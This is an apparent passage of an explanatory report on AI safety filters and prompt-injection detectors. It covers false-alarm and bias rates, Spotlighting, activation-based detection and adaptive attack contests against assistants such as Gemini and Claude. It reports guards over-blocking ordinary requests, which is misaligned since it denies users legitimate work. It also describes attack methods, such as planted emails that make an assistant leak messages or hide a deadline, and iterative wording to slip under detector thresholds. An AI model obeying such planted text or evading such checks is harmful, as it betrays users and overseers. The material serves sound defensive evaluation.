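Oblakov and colleagues found a similar difference between benchmarks when they tested 35 guards. The median false positive rate was 10% on XSTest and 58% on the hard OR-Bench prompts. Their own model did worse than both medians, at 36% and 61%. Further training cut its OR-Bench rate to about 20%, but the model missed 11.6% of disguised harmful requests in another test, up from 9.7%. They did not adopt that version.

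False alarms should be much rarer in ordinary use, because most people rarely ask questions that sound dangerous. *PGuard* (2026) tested versions of its developers' own guard on real harmless text traffic. On average, the versions blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of queries and 2.3% to 2.8% of replies. If a company's staff sent 10,000 harmless requests a day, a 4% false alarm rate would still mean 400 interruptions a day.

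### A harassment complaint that quotes slurs

An HR investigator might paste an employee's harassment complaint, which quotes a colleague's slurs, into the assistant and ask for a summary.

A request filter that reads only the investigator's instruction will let it through. If the filter also reads the pasted complaint, it may block the request because of the slurs. The closest public test uses counter-speech, which quotes or refers to hate to object to it. Sabadin and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3Guard model flagged 64% to 66% of these harmless statements. The rate for complaints might be lower, because a full complaint gives a filter more context than a short rebuttal does, and Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services did better on a collection of longer comments.

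A response filter's effect depends on how the assistant words the summary. "The employee reports repeated racist insults" contains no slur and would probably pass. A summary that quotes the insults might not pass, yet the investigator may need the exact words to decide whether the colleague broke company rules. Automatic rephrasing could be worse than a block, because the investigator might mistake a softened version for what the colleague said.

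A response filter that doesn't receive the user's request lacks an important clue that a quotation is legitimate. Oblakov and colleagues tested their model on replies without the requests. In one small Russian set drawn from jailbreak attempts, the model wrongly flagged 40 of 71 harmless replies. The assistant had refused to help in 40 of the 71, and the model flagged 22 of those refusals.

A context-aware filter would evaluate the instruction, complaint and summary together. It could classify the slurs as evidence and allow them, perhaps with a warning, but still block a user's request for new insults in the same style. Islam and colleagues built a guard that does part of this. Before deciding, it compares the most plausible harmless reading of a request with the most plausible harmful one.

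Even this filter couldn't use the text to distinguish an investigator from someone who pastes the same complaint and asks for the same summary in order to mock the employee. More context would help, but Sabadin and colleagues point out that collecting it exposes more private conversation to analysis.

It makes sense for vendors to let administrators relax the filter, because administrators know which employees investigate complaints. Microsoft's per-conversation switch works this way, but the switch doesn't affect images, so an investigator may still have trouble with screenshots of abusive messages.

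### Dialects, languages and groups

Filters make mistakes more often for some groups than for others. Sabadin and colleagues describe two 2019 studies that drew attention to this problem. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Some of the bias came from the people who labelled the training examples. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect. Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all of them.

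More recent research suggests that dialect still affects language models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, which score possible replies during a language model's training, were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for text in African American Language than for text in White Mainstream English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites disproportionate flagging of text that resembles African American English as a continuing concern. Neither paper gives a false positive rate for a current guard model, so the 2019 figure can't be used to estimate the size of the problem in today's products.

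Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages, using statements that native speakers had written or checked. Some statements were harmless but shared features with hate speech, such as the name of a group or a quoted insult. Others were hateful but contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The table gives results for the two larger guard models in four of the languages.

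| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful missed | PolyGuard 7B: harmless flagged | PolyGuard 7B: hateful missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3Guard 8B missed more than three-quarters of the hateful statements in Hindi, so it would give Hindi speakers the least protection from abuse, even though it raised the fewest false alarms in that language. The larger Qwen3Guard models separated hateful from harmless statements substantially better than the smallest one in nine languages, but the models differed little in Arabic and Hindi.

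The guard models in this test were designed for evaluating requests to an assistant, not for moderating hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds content-safety systems, though they didn't test its products.

In other comparisons, guards didn't always score highest in English, and the gap between languages depended on the model. In *TRACE*, 17 of the 18 guards scored higher in Chinese than in English on both requests and replies. Manohararajah and Thangarasa found that Llama Guard 4's average F1 on requests fell from 75.8 in English to 56.3 in five other languages, while Qwen3Guard 4B's fell only from 89.9 to 88.3.

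A multinational company needs large samples to compare a filter's error rates across languages. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a filter with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and tested it on 100 examples per language. Chance alone produced an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the highest and lowest measured error rates.

Errors also vary with the group a message mentions. Hartmann and colleagues gave Google's moderation service 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, and it labelled 385 as toxic. The commercial services often treated the name of a group as a sign of hate. At work, such a filter might block an ordinary message about a religious holiday or a disabled colleague's equipment. These tests date from 2024, and Google may have changed the service since.

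### How well public tests represent workplace messages

*Detoxifying Toxic Communication* (2026) describes workplace toxicity as often subtle rudeness, and notes that research on detecting and rewriting toxic text relies mainly on public social media. A colleague who repeatedly dismisses someone's ideas in polite language may never use a word that appears in a hate-speech benchmark.

*A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (2020) tested five detectors on software developers' chat messages and code reviews, in which programmers comment on each other's work. Two of the detectors did moderately well on chat but were unreliable on the more formal code reviews. Snippets of computer code caused some of the errors. The detectors also had trouble with self-criticism, because a word that insults a colleague can express modesty when developers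 use it about their own work.

The researchers retrained two models on developers' messages, and both improved. A filter may therefore do poorly on workplace messages partly because its training examples came from elsewhere. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of methods for software teams, adds that giving a model the surrounding discussion can help it recognise harmless language.

Desai and colleagues designed *SafeGPT* for workplaces but tested it on small synthetic datasets. It made no errors on the set for toxic content and other policy violations, but the published rates suggest that this set contained only about 30 harmless examples, so a true false positive rate of nearly 10% could have gone unnoticed. In a separate test of enterprise scenarios, it wrongly flagged 78.6% of the harmless prompts, often because they mentioned internal projects. Desai and colleagues nevertheless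 claim a false positive rate below 12% in their introduction. The enterprise test mainly concerned confidential information, but it shows that ordinary company vocabulary can cause false positives.

Error rates can vary widely even between public datasets. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Amazon's service wrongly flagged 7.5% of harmless text in one collection of long online comments and 44.2% in another of short posts. The types of mistakes are more likely than the rates to carry over to a company's own messages, since employees also quote insults and mention religious or ethnic groups. To estimate its error rates, a company would need to label a sample of its messages and run the filter on them.

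### Profiling and discrimination

Some workplace harm depends on why someone makes a request. Suppose a manager asks the assistant to list everyone on the team who has taken more than ten days of leave since January. The list might include people on parental or sick leave. The manager would word the request the same way whether checking the payroll or choosing whom to dismiss.

A benchmark that gives this request a single label can't test whether a filter distinguishes the two purposes. A high score on hate speech would also be little evidence of how well Slack's block on profiling or Microsoft's "fairness concerns" category works. Islam and colleagues report that their own guard had an F1 of 100 on toxic language and hate speech, but 84.9 on stereotypes and unfair discrimination, its lowest score in any category.

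Even that lower score may not measure discrimination in employment. Developers define the category in different ways, and the written policy for HiveTraceGuard-Pro describes it only as "protected trait hate". A polite request to rank job applicants by age might not fit that description.

A better test would keep the wording the same and vary the user's role and purpose. Sabadin and colleagues propose a similar approach for child safety, where a request to keep a secret could come from a stranger or from a sibling planning a surprise. They know of no public dataset that pairs messages this way for grooming, coercion or scams.

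An employer can also test the assistant's answers for bias. Hartmann and colleagues checked moderation services by changing only the name of a group in neutral sentences and comparing the scores. An employer could give the assistant pairs of performance records that differ only in the employee's age or sex and see whether the assessments change. This could reveal discrimination even if no single reply is offensive, but it wouldn't show whether a manager had a legitimate reason to ask for the assessment.

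## Laboratory tests of prompt-injection and jailbreak detectors

The same words can be an ordinary request or an attack, depending on who wrote them. An assistant should probably help if a purchasing manager asks it to pay an invoice, but it should not if a supplier hides the same request in an email. A detector that receives only the text can't always distinguish these cases.

Developers mainly use two methods against planted instructions. They can run a separate detector that scores each text as a possible attack, or mark outside text so the model can tell it apart from the user's request.

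### How a detector scores text

Most injection detectors are small classifiers trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. They use scores and thresholds the same way toxic-content filters do.

The fifteen detectors that Liu (2026) compared in *Passing the Test You Trained On* can process only 512 to 2,048 tokens at once, which is a practical problem for long emails. Some detectors cut off the excess text, so they would miss an instruction near the end. Others split the text into segments and use the highest segment score, which makes a false alarm more likely when a harmless email is long.

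Microsoft says its detector, Prompt Shields, recognises attacks in a user's prompt that try to change the system's rules or that use invented conversation turns, role-play or encoded text. In documents, it also checks for commands such as those to steal or delete data, falsify information, commit fraud or spread malware. For each request, it returns a yes or no on whether it detected an attack. Developers who use it in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, can set it to block attacks or only record them.

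Microsoft trained Prompt Shields on a private dataset, according to *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which describes a public prompt-injection contest. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a public test contains examples from that dataset.

### Spotlighting: marking untrusted text

Spotlighting doesn't try to recognise attacks. It changes all outside text before the model receives it, and adds an explanation of the change to the system's instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe its three forms:

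- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the outside text and tells the model not to obey anything between the markers.
- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so "the meeting is on Tuesday" becomes "the^meeting^is^on^Tuesday". The marking then runs through the whole text instead of appearing only at its edges.
- Encoding converts the text into a format such as base64, which represents it as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A capable model can decode this as it works.

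Hines and colleagues tested Spotlighting on text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, all long out of date. They generated 1,000 documents containing instructions to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole reply. A looser count that included any reply the attack affected showed the same trends.

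Without a defence, roughly 50% to 60% of the attacks worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo when it summarised documents. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference, while delimiting cut the success rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% for summaries and 8.0% for questions about documents. Encoding reduced it to 0% for summaries and 1.8% for questions. On GPT-4, the success rate with datamarking was 1.0% for questions.

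When Microsoft announced Spotlighting as a product feature, it repeated the paper's headline claim that the attack success rate fell from over 50% to below 2%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, only encoding brought the rate that low, and it also made the model much worse at ordinary language tasks. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for stronger models such as GPT-4, which processed encoded text well. Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests.

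Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the markers can imitate them. Simple datamarking fails on text without spaces, so they suggest placing the marks at random positions and changing the mark for every request. A mark of *k* characters from a set of *N* has *N*^*k* possible values, so five characters from a set of 20 would give 3.2 million.

Microsoft's preview of Spotlighting for developers encodes documents in base64 and is off by default. The encoding makes documents longer, which can raise costs and push a large file over the model's input limit. The model's replies occasionally mention the encoding when the user hasn't asked about it.

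### Later tests of Spotlighting

AgentDojo is a public benchmark in which an assistant uses tools to carry out simulated office, Slack, travel and banking tasks. *RAISED* (2026) explains that AgentDojo's standard version of Spotlighting is delimiting, which Hines and colleagues advise against.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested it on GPT-4o. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) gives results for three other models. Both papers also tested a detector that screens what the tools return.

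| Model | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: delimiting | Attack success: detector | Tasks completed without attacks: no defence | Tasks completed without attacks: delimiting | Tasks completed without attacks: detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 42% | 8% | 83% | 72% | 41% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 4% | 62% | 70% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 13% | 5% | 49% | 51% | 34% |
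| Qwen3 32B | 30% | 25% | 6% | 84% | 80% | 37% |

Putting delimiters around the outside text lowered attack success by only 3 to 16 percentage points. Repeating the user's request after the outside text worked better on all four models, and on GPT-4o it cut attack success to 28% without reducing the number of completed tasks. The detector stopped far more attacks, but GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B completed at most half as many ordinary tasks with it on.

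Neither test covered datamarking or encoding, so these results don't contradict the 2024 figures for those forms. They do show that "uses Spotlighting" is too vague for a buyer to judge a product by.

### Detecting attacks from the model's activations

TaskTracker looks for the effect of an attack inside the model. It records the model's internal activations before and after the model processes outside text, then applies a simple classifier to the difference:

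score = *w* · (*a*_after − *a*_before) + *b*.

The two *a* terms are lists of activation values, and *w* and *b* are numbers that the classifier learned from examples. A high score suggests that the outside text has moved the model away from the user's task. This method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that reaches a model through another firm's service cannot use it.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested another classifier that uses activations, built on Llama 3.1 8B. It caught 68% of indirect injections at a false positive rate of 3.5%. A Llama model that was asked whether a text was an attack caught 46% at the same false positive rate. Across four wordings of the question, detection ranged from 11%, with 1.4% false positives, to 93%, with 18.9% false positives.

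### Detection at a 1% false positive rate

Detectors are easier to compare when their thresholds are set to produce the same share of false alarms. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, compared detectors this way on 300 messages from Tensor Trust, a public collection of attacks. Half were attempts to extract a secret or override the system's instructions. The other half were harmless, though many contained words such as "password".

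The first seven models in the table are decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The last two are ordinary language models that had to answer with a single token.

| Model | Attacks caught at default threshold | Attacks caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tev1-0.8B | 11% | 23% |
| Laya-421M | 61% | 61% |
| d1-3B | 57% | 81% |
| Nimble-9B | 73% | 79% |
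| Tev1-4B | 73% | 96% |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 82% | 99% |
| Clef-27B | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 52% | 95% |
| Gemma4-8B | 67% | 97% |

A better threshold helped Qwen3.5-4B almost as much as a better model would have. With only 150 harmless messages, a 1% false positive rate is one or two messages, so the last column depends heavily on a couple of borderline cases. All but the two smallest models had no false positives at the default threshold, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 2.4%.

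Qwen3.5-4B was slower when allowed to reason before answering, and it ran out of tokens on 63 messages, 59 of them attacks. The test treated unfinished answers as "harmless", a design flaw that meant the model caught only 55% of attacks. Treating them as attacks would have raised this to about 95%, but would also have flagged four harmless messages.

### A commercial detector and fifteen open models

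*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems, including Lakera Guard, a commercial service. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells guardrails. At its default settings, Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts in the same test. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of harmless prompts, but it took about 1.25 seconds per prompt, versus 0.21 for Lakera Guard.

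Many of these harmless prompts were innocent questions written in the style of a jailbreak, such as a role-play. Waibl and colleagues judged prompts by their purpose, so they counted these as harmless. A security team that wants to know about every attempt to get around the rules might prefer them flagged.

On two public sets of prompt injections, Lakera Guard caught 95.6% with 14.4% false positives. PIGuard, a free detector, caught 92.1% with 0.3% false positives. The best general-purpose model caught 69.2%, but it was instructed to look for harmful content rather than injections, so different instructions might have improved its score.

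Of the 19 systems in the jailbreak test, 17 caught fewer than half of the requests disguised with ASCII art, which draws words as pictures made of characters. The other two caught at least half but also flagged most of the harmless ASCII art.

Oblakov and colleagues also ran their fifteen-model comparison on 4,417 injection attacks in English and in Russian translation. In English, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B caught 90%, their own HiveTraceGuard-Pro caught 88%, and Llama Guard 4 came last with 66%. In Russian, HiveTraceGuard-Pro caught 99.9% and the next best model 93%. But at least 27% of the Russian test set overlapped with HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data.

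This test contained no harmless prompts, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. In a separate test, HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 1.6% of harmless Russian requests in normal spelling. The rate rose to 26.2% when the researchers converted the requests to look as if someone had typed them with the wrong keyboard layout, as can happen when an employee forgets to switch languages.

### False alarms from suspicious words

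NotInject tests whether a detector reacts to individual words, using harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three words common in attacks. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran eight general safety guards on it, including their own.

Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word, 5.3% with two and 10.6% with three. With three words, Qwen3Guard flagged 3.5%, WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 flagged 2.7% each, NemoGuard 1.8% and Llama Guard 3 0.9%. ShieldGemma and the researchers' own LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms. Each group contained only about 113 prompts, so a single prompt changes the rate by about one percentage point.

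A low score on NotInject is good only if the guard also catches attacks. In a test by Waibl and colleagues, the smallest ShieldGemma model caught 18% of plainly harmful requests.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) measures both missed attacks and false alarms, using a test set of real attacks and harmless prompts with similar wording. With its threshold set to flag 1% of the harmless prompts, the detector LLM Guard caught none of the attacks. At 5%, it caught 0.3%. Changing the threshold could not have made it useful on this set without causing too many false alarms.

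### Tests on the text that assistants read

An assistant that uses tools reads many calendar entries, database records and short confirmations, which look different from the prompts in most attack collections. Liu tested detectors on such text from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu first replayed the benchmarks' tool calls without any attack to obtain text that was certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls and labelled every output that changed as malicious. A third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied emails, tables and answers about computer code.

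The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags at least one harmless output in it.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught at 1% false positives | τ-bench attacks caught at 1% false positives | BIPIA attacks caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
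| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard, which did very well in the test by Waibl and colleagues, was also the best detector on BIPIA but missed almost every attack on AgentDojo. Much of this difference comes from its training data, which included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. The BIPIA attacks in Liu's test were not in that data, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of documents.

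Training on an attack didn't help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was new. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. It caught 52% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 56% of the outputs containing the other nine. Horizon-Labs, whose training data had no detectable overlap with any of the benchmarks, did best on both sets of tool outputs. Its developers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool responses.

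False alarms were more consistent across benchmarks, as detectors that flagged a lot of harmless text on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench too. The flagged text was often trivial. For example, PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password change. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's records cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, so the formatting alone caused many of its errors.

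Small error rates also add up over a task. If a detector wrongly flags each output with probability *f*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* outputs is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. AgentDojo's tasks average about 3.5 outputs. For ProtectAI v2, the formula gives a false alarm in about 71% of tasks, close to the measured 69.1%. This accumulation probably explains why the detectors in the earlier AgentDojo tests blocked so many ordinary tasks.

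Long emails may be even harder for detectors. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on long synthetic inputs, and none kept both error rates below 20% when the task was to summarise emails. Four flagged either every harmless email or none of the malicious ones. Prompt Guard 2 caught every attack but flagged 95% of the harmless emails, compared with fewer than 1% of harmless outputs in Liu's tests. Splitting long text into segments could explain part of that gap.

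*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested models on web pages and found that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false positive rate of the frontier models, at roughly 4% to 5%. However, a specialised detector with only 0.8 billion parameters had a better F1 score than any of the general models. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction during a task, it had flagged the same attack in a separate detection test. Recognising an attack when asked about it is evidently easier than ignoring it during other work, which is a good reason to run detection as a separate step.

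### Blocking or logging when attacks are rare

In a hypothetical example, 20 of an assistant's 100,000 daily requests contain attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests would, on average, catch 19 attacks a day, miss one and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

If *p* is the share of requests that contain attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

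*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

Here that is just under 2%.

If the company blocks every flagged request, it stops 19 attacks and interrupts about 1,000 pieces of ordinary work. Employees may accept the interruptions if they can rephrase the request or carry on without the flagged email, but are less likely to if each false alarm ends a long task.

If the company only logs the alarms, nobody's work stops, but all 20 attacks reach the model. A zero-click theft could be over before anyone opens the log. Someone also has to review about 1,020 alarms a day, which would take 34 hours at two minutes each.

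Microsoft suggests that developers who get too many false positives switch from blocking to logging, or exempt trusted sources from the check. An exemption would reduce false alarms, but attacks from a hijacked trusted account would go unchecked. A company could instead block only the highest-scoring inputs and log the rest. It could also require the user's approval before a flagged request sends or deletes anything.

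In this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.019%, or one in 5,000, for half of the alarms to be real. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, a tester would need to run nearly 16,000 harmless requests without a false alarm, but Delaunay's test included 150 harmless requests.

### Attacks written for a particular detector

The attacks in all of these tests came from a fixed collection or followed a fixed recipe, so none were adaptive. Liu therefore treats the measured detection rates as upper limits on how well the detectors would do against someone who targets them. Oblakov and colleagues also didn't test HiveTraceGuard-Pro against adaptive attacks.

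Even a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a second model to remove suspicious instructions from tool outputs before GPT-4o read them, and none of the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded. They concluded that researchers need benchmarks with stronger attacks, because such a simple defence was enough.

An attacker needs only one wording that scores below the detector's threshold, and tests on a fixed set of prompts can't measure how hard it is to find one. Anyone can download PIGuard or HiveTraceGuard-Pro and test drafts in private, so the defender might see only the version that works. Microsoft doesn't publish the model behind Prompt Shields, but a paying customer can still submit text and see whether it gets flagged.

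## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

A real attacker whose email fails can reword it and send another, and adaptive tests let the test attackers do the same. They design their attacks after the defence is built, whereas in a fixed test the developers may already know the attacks when they build it. The result of an adaptive test therefore depends on how skilled the attackers are, how many attempts they get and how much they learn from each failure.

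The two kinds of test can give very different results. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested published defences with stronger attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) says that such attacks easily bypass defences whose reported attack success rate had been 0%.

### A contest on a simulated email assistant

The LLMail-Inject contest is the public experiment with adaptive attackers whose setup is closest to a workplace assistant. Participants wrote emails to an imaginary user, trying to make the user's language-model assistant call a tool that the user had not authorised. The organisers varied the model, the way the assistant retrieved emails, and the defences, which included Prompt Shields, Spotlighting and TaskTracker. The 839 participants submitted 208,095 different attacks.

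An instruction planted in an email has no effect if the assistant never retrieves that email. When the assistant searches for relevant messages, the attacker has to write an email that matches the user's likely question, gets past the detector and still makes the model follow the instruction. Tests that place the malicious text directly in the prompt skip the retrieval step and may overstate the danger.

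The organisers released all the submissions, so other developers can test their own detectors on them. But the participants wrote the submissions to beat the contest's defences, so for a new detector they are only another fixed test set.

### Google's automated attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind automates what the contestants did by hand. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that continuously writes and revises attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

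In their example, a user regularly asks Gemini to summarise and sort unread emails. An outsider sends an email with instructions to forward the user's private messages. The outsider may guess the request but doesn't know what the private messages say, so the attack has to work whatever they contain. The program therefore practises on *N* invented conversations containing invented secrets. For each draft *x*, it calculates

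success rate = (*A*₁(*x*) + *A*₂(*x*) + … + *A*_*N*(*x*)) / *N*,

where *A*ᵢ(*x*) is 1 if Gemini produces a tool call that would send out the secret in conversation *i*, and 0 if it doesn't. The program revises the draft to raise this rate, and the researchers then measure how well the final version works on new conversations. In the harder setting for the attacker, the program sees only Gemini's output. In the easier one it can also use the probabilities behind the output, which can reveal that a failed draft came close.

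The researchers tested several defences against fixed attacks, then against adapted ones. Many defences that did well against the fixed attacks failed after small changes to the attack. They also found that models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. The ability to follow instructions extends to planted ones, and a less capable model may ignore a planted instruction only because it can't carry it out.

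SecurityWeek reported that Google then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on attacks found this way, which made it more resistant. Shi and colleagues say such training need not make a model noticeably worse at other tasks, but they don't consider it enough by itself because nobody can list every possible attack.

Those tests covered the model without the guardrails that Google adds in its products. A Workspace customer would learn more from the tests Gavish described in April 2026, in which Google simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other Workspace apps. Google runs the attacks on a standard set of material with and without a particular defence to measure how much that defence contributes. Gavish gives no results for Workspace and says only that training has lowered the success rate of attacks, without saying by how much.

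Running the same attacks with a defence on and off is also not an adaptive test, because a real attacker would reword an attack that the defence stopped. Google generates variants of known attacks, trains its defences on some of them and tests on others. The test attacks are new to the defence but have the same origins as the training attacks, which can inflate a detector's score, as it did for PIGuard on BIPIA. Google partly compensates by running a separate program that does revise its attacks, and adds the program's findings to the catalogue used to generate variants.

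### Large public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Indirect injections had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks by the user. The rates were 29.8% and 7.8% respectively for breaches of confidentiality, and 15.9% and 4.8% for producing prohibited content.

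These averages are more useful for comparing the two kinds of attack than for estimating how often either works, because they are not simple shares of all attempts. The overall share is only 3.4% (62,000 out of 1.8 million). When the researchers ran a selected subset of the attacks, the success rate approached 100% for most models by the tenth query. The attacks also worked on models that were not in the competition.

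Gray Swan, a security company, ran a second competition, sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers, some of which had models in the test. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To win, an attack usually had to make the model do something harmful and hide it from the user. A program checked whether the model had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model judged whether the final reply revealed it.

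In one scenario, a user asks the assistant for a summary of urgent emails. A fake marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a summary that looks normal and misses the deadline. No data leaves the company, so blocking the routes by which data could leave would not prevent this.

The participants succeeded 8,648 times. Dziemian and colleagues counted every attempt, including drafts that participants never submitted for judging, which gives an overall success rate of 3.2%. Counting only the 67,634 submissions would have given 12.8%. The rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

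Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of successful attacks, but participants still got through to it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. They got through to Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a platform uses would therefore do best to practise on the most resistant one available. Some attacks needed hardly any rewriting. One group of 63 near-identical texts worked across 21 scenarios and nine models.

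Participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which is more than an outsider would usually know. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn. That seems too strong, because a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and more people like them might have pushed the rates higher. Most of the models ran with their reasoning turned off, which may have made them easier to manipulate. In the reruns, 35% of attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded without reasoning and 30% with it.

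### Results in Anthropic's system cards

When developers release a new model, they often publish a system card describing how they tested it. Anthropic's cards report prompt-injection results for the model with and without extra safeguards. The first row of the table comes from VentureBeat's report on the Claude Opus 4.6 card, and the last row comes from its later report on the Opus 4.8 card. The browser results come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card. In the computer-use test, the model operates a graphical interface as a person would.

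| Model | Test | Attack success without safeguards | Attack success with safeguards |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browser | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Browser | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt | 7.0% | 2.1% |

Safeguards cut the browser rate for Opus 4.6 by more than 90%, but the computer-use rate by only about 25%. The tests differ in other ways, but the 200 attempts probably explain part of the gap, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once.

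Results also depend heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without any safeguards. A buyer who saw only that result would badly misjudge how the model behaves when it operates a computer.

Newer models do much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (24 July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 presents the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded in the card's 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

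If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of a larger set, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence. But attackers would look for scenarios that work rather than choose them at random. The results come from Anthropic's own tests and safeguards, and might not apply to another company's assistant that used the same model with different tools and guardrails.

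### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker's chance of at least one success grows with repeated attempts, just as a detector's chance of at least one false alarm grows with repeated checks. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a hypothetical success rate of 5% per attempt, the chance is 64% after twenty attempts and 95% after 59. If a better defence reduced *p* to 0.5%, the chance after twenty attempts would be 9.5%, and the attacker would need 139 attempts instead of 14 for an even chance of success.

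Real attempts are not independent, and this can make a large difference over many attempts. In a Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

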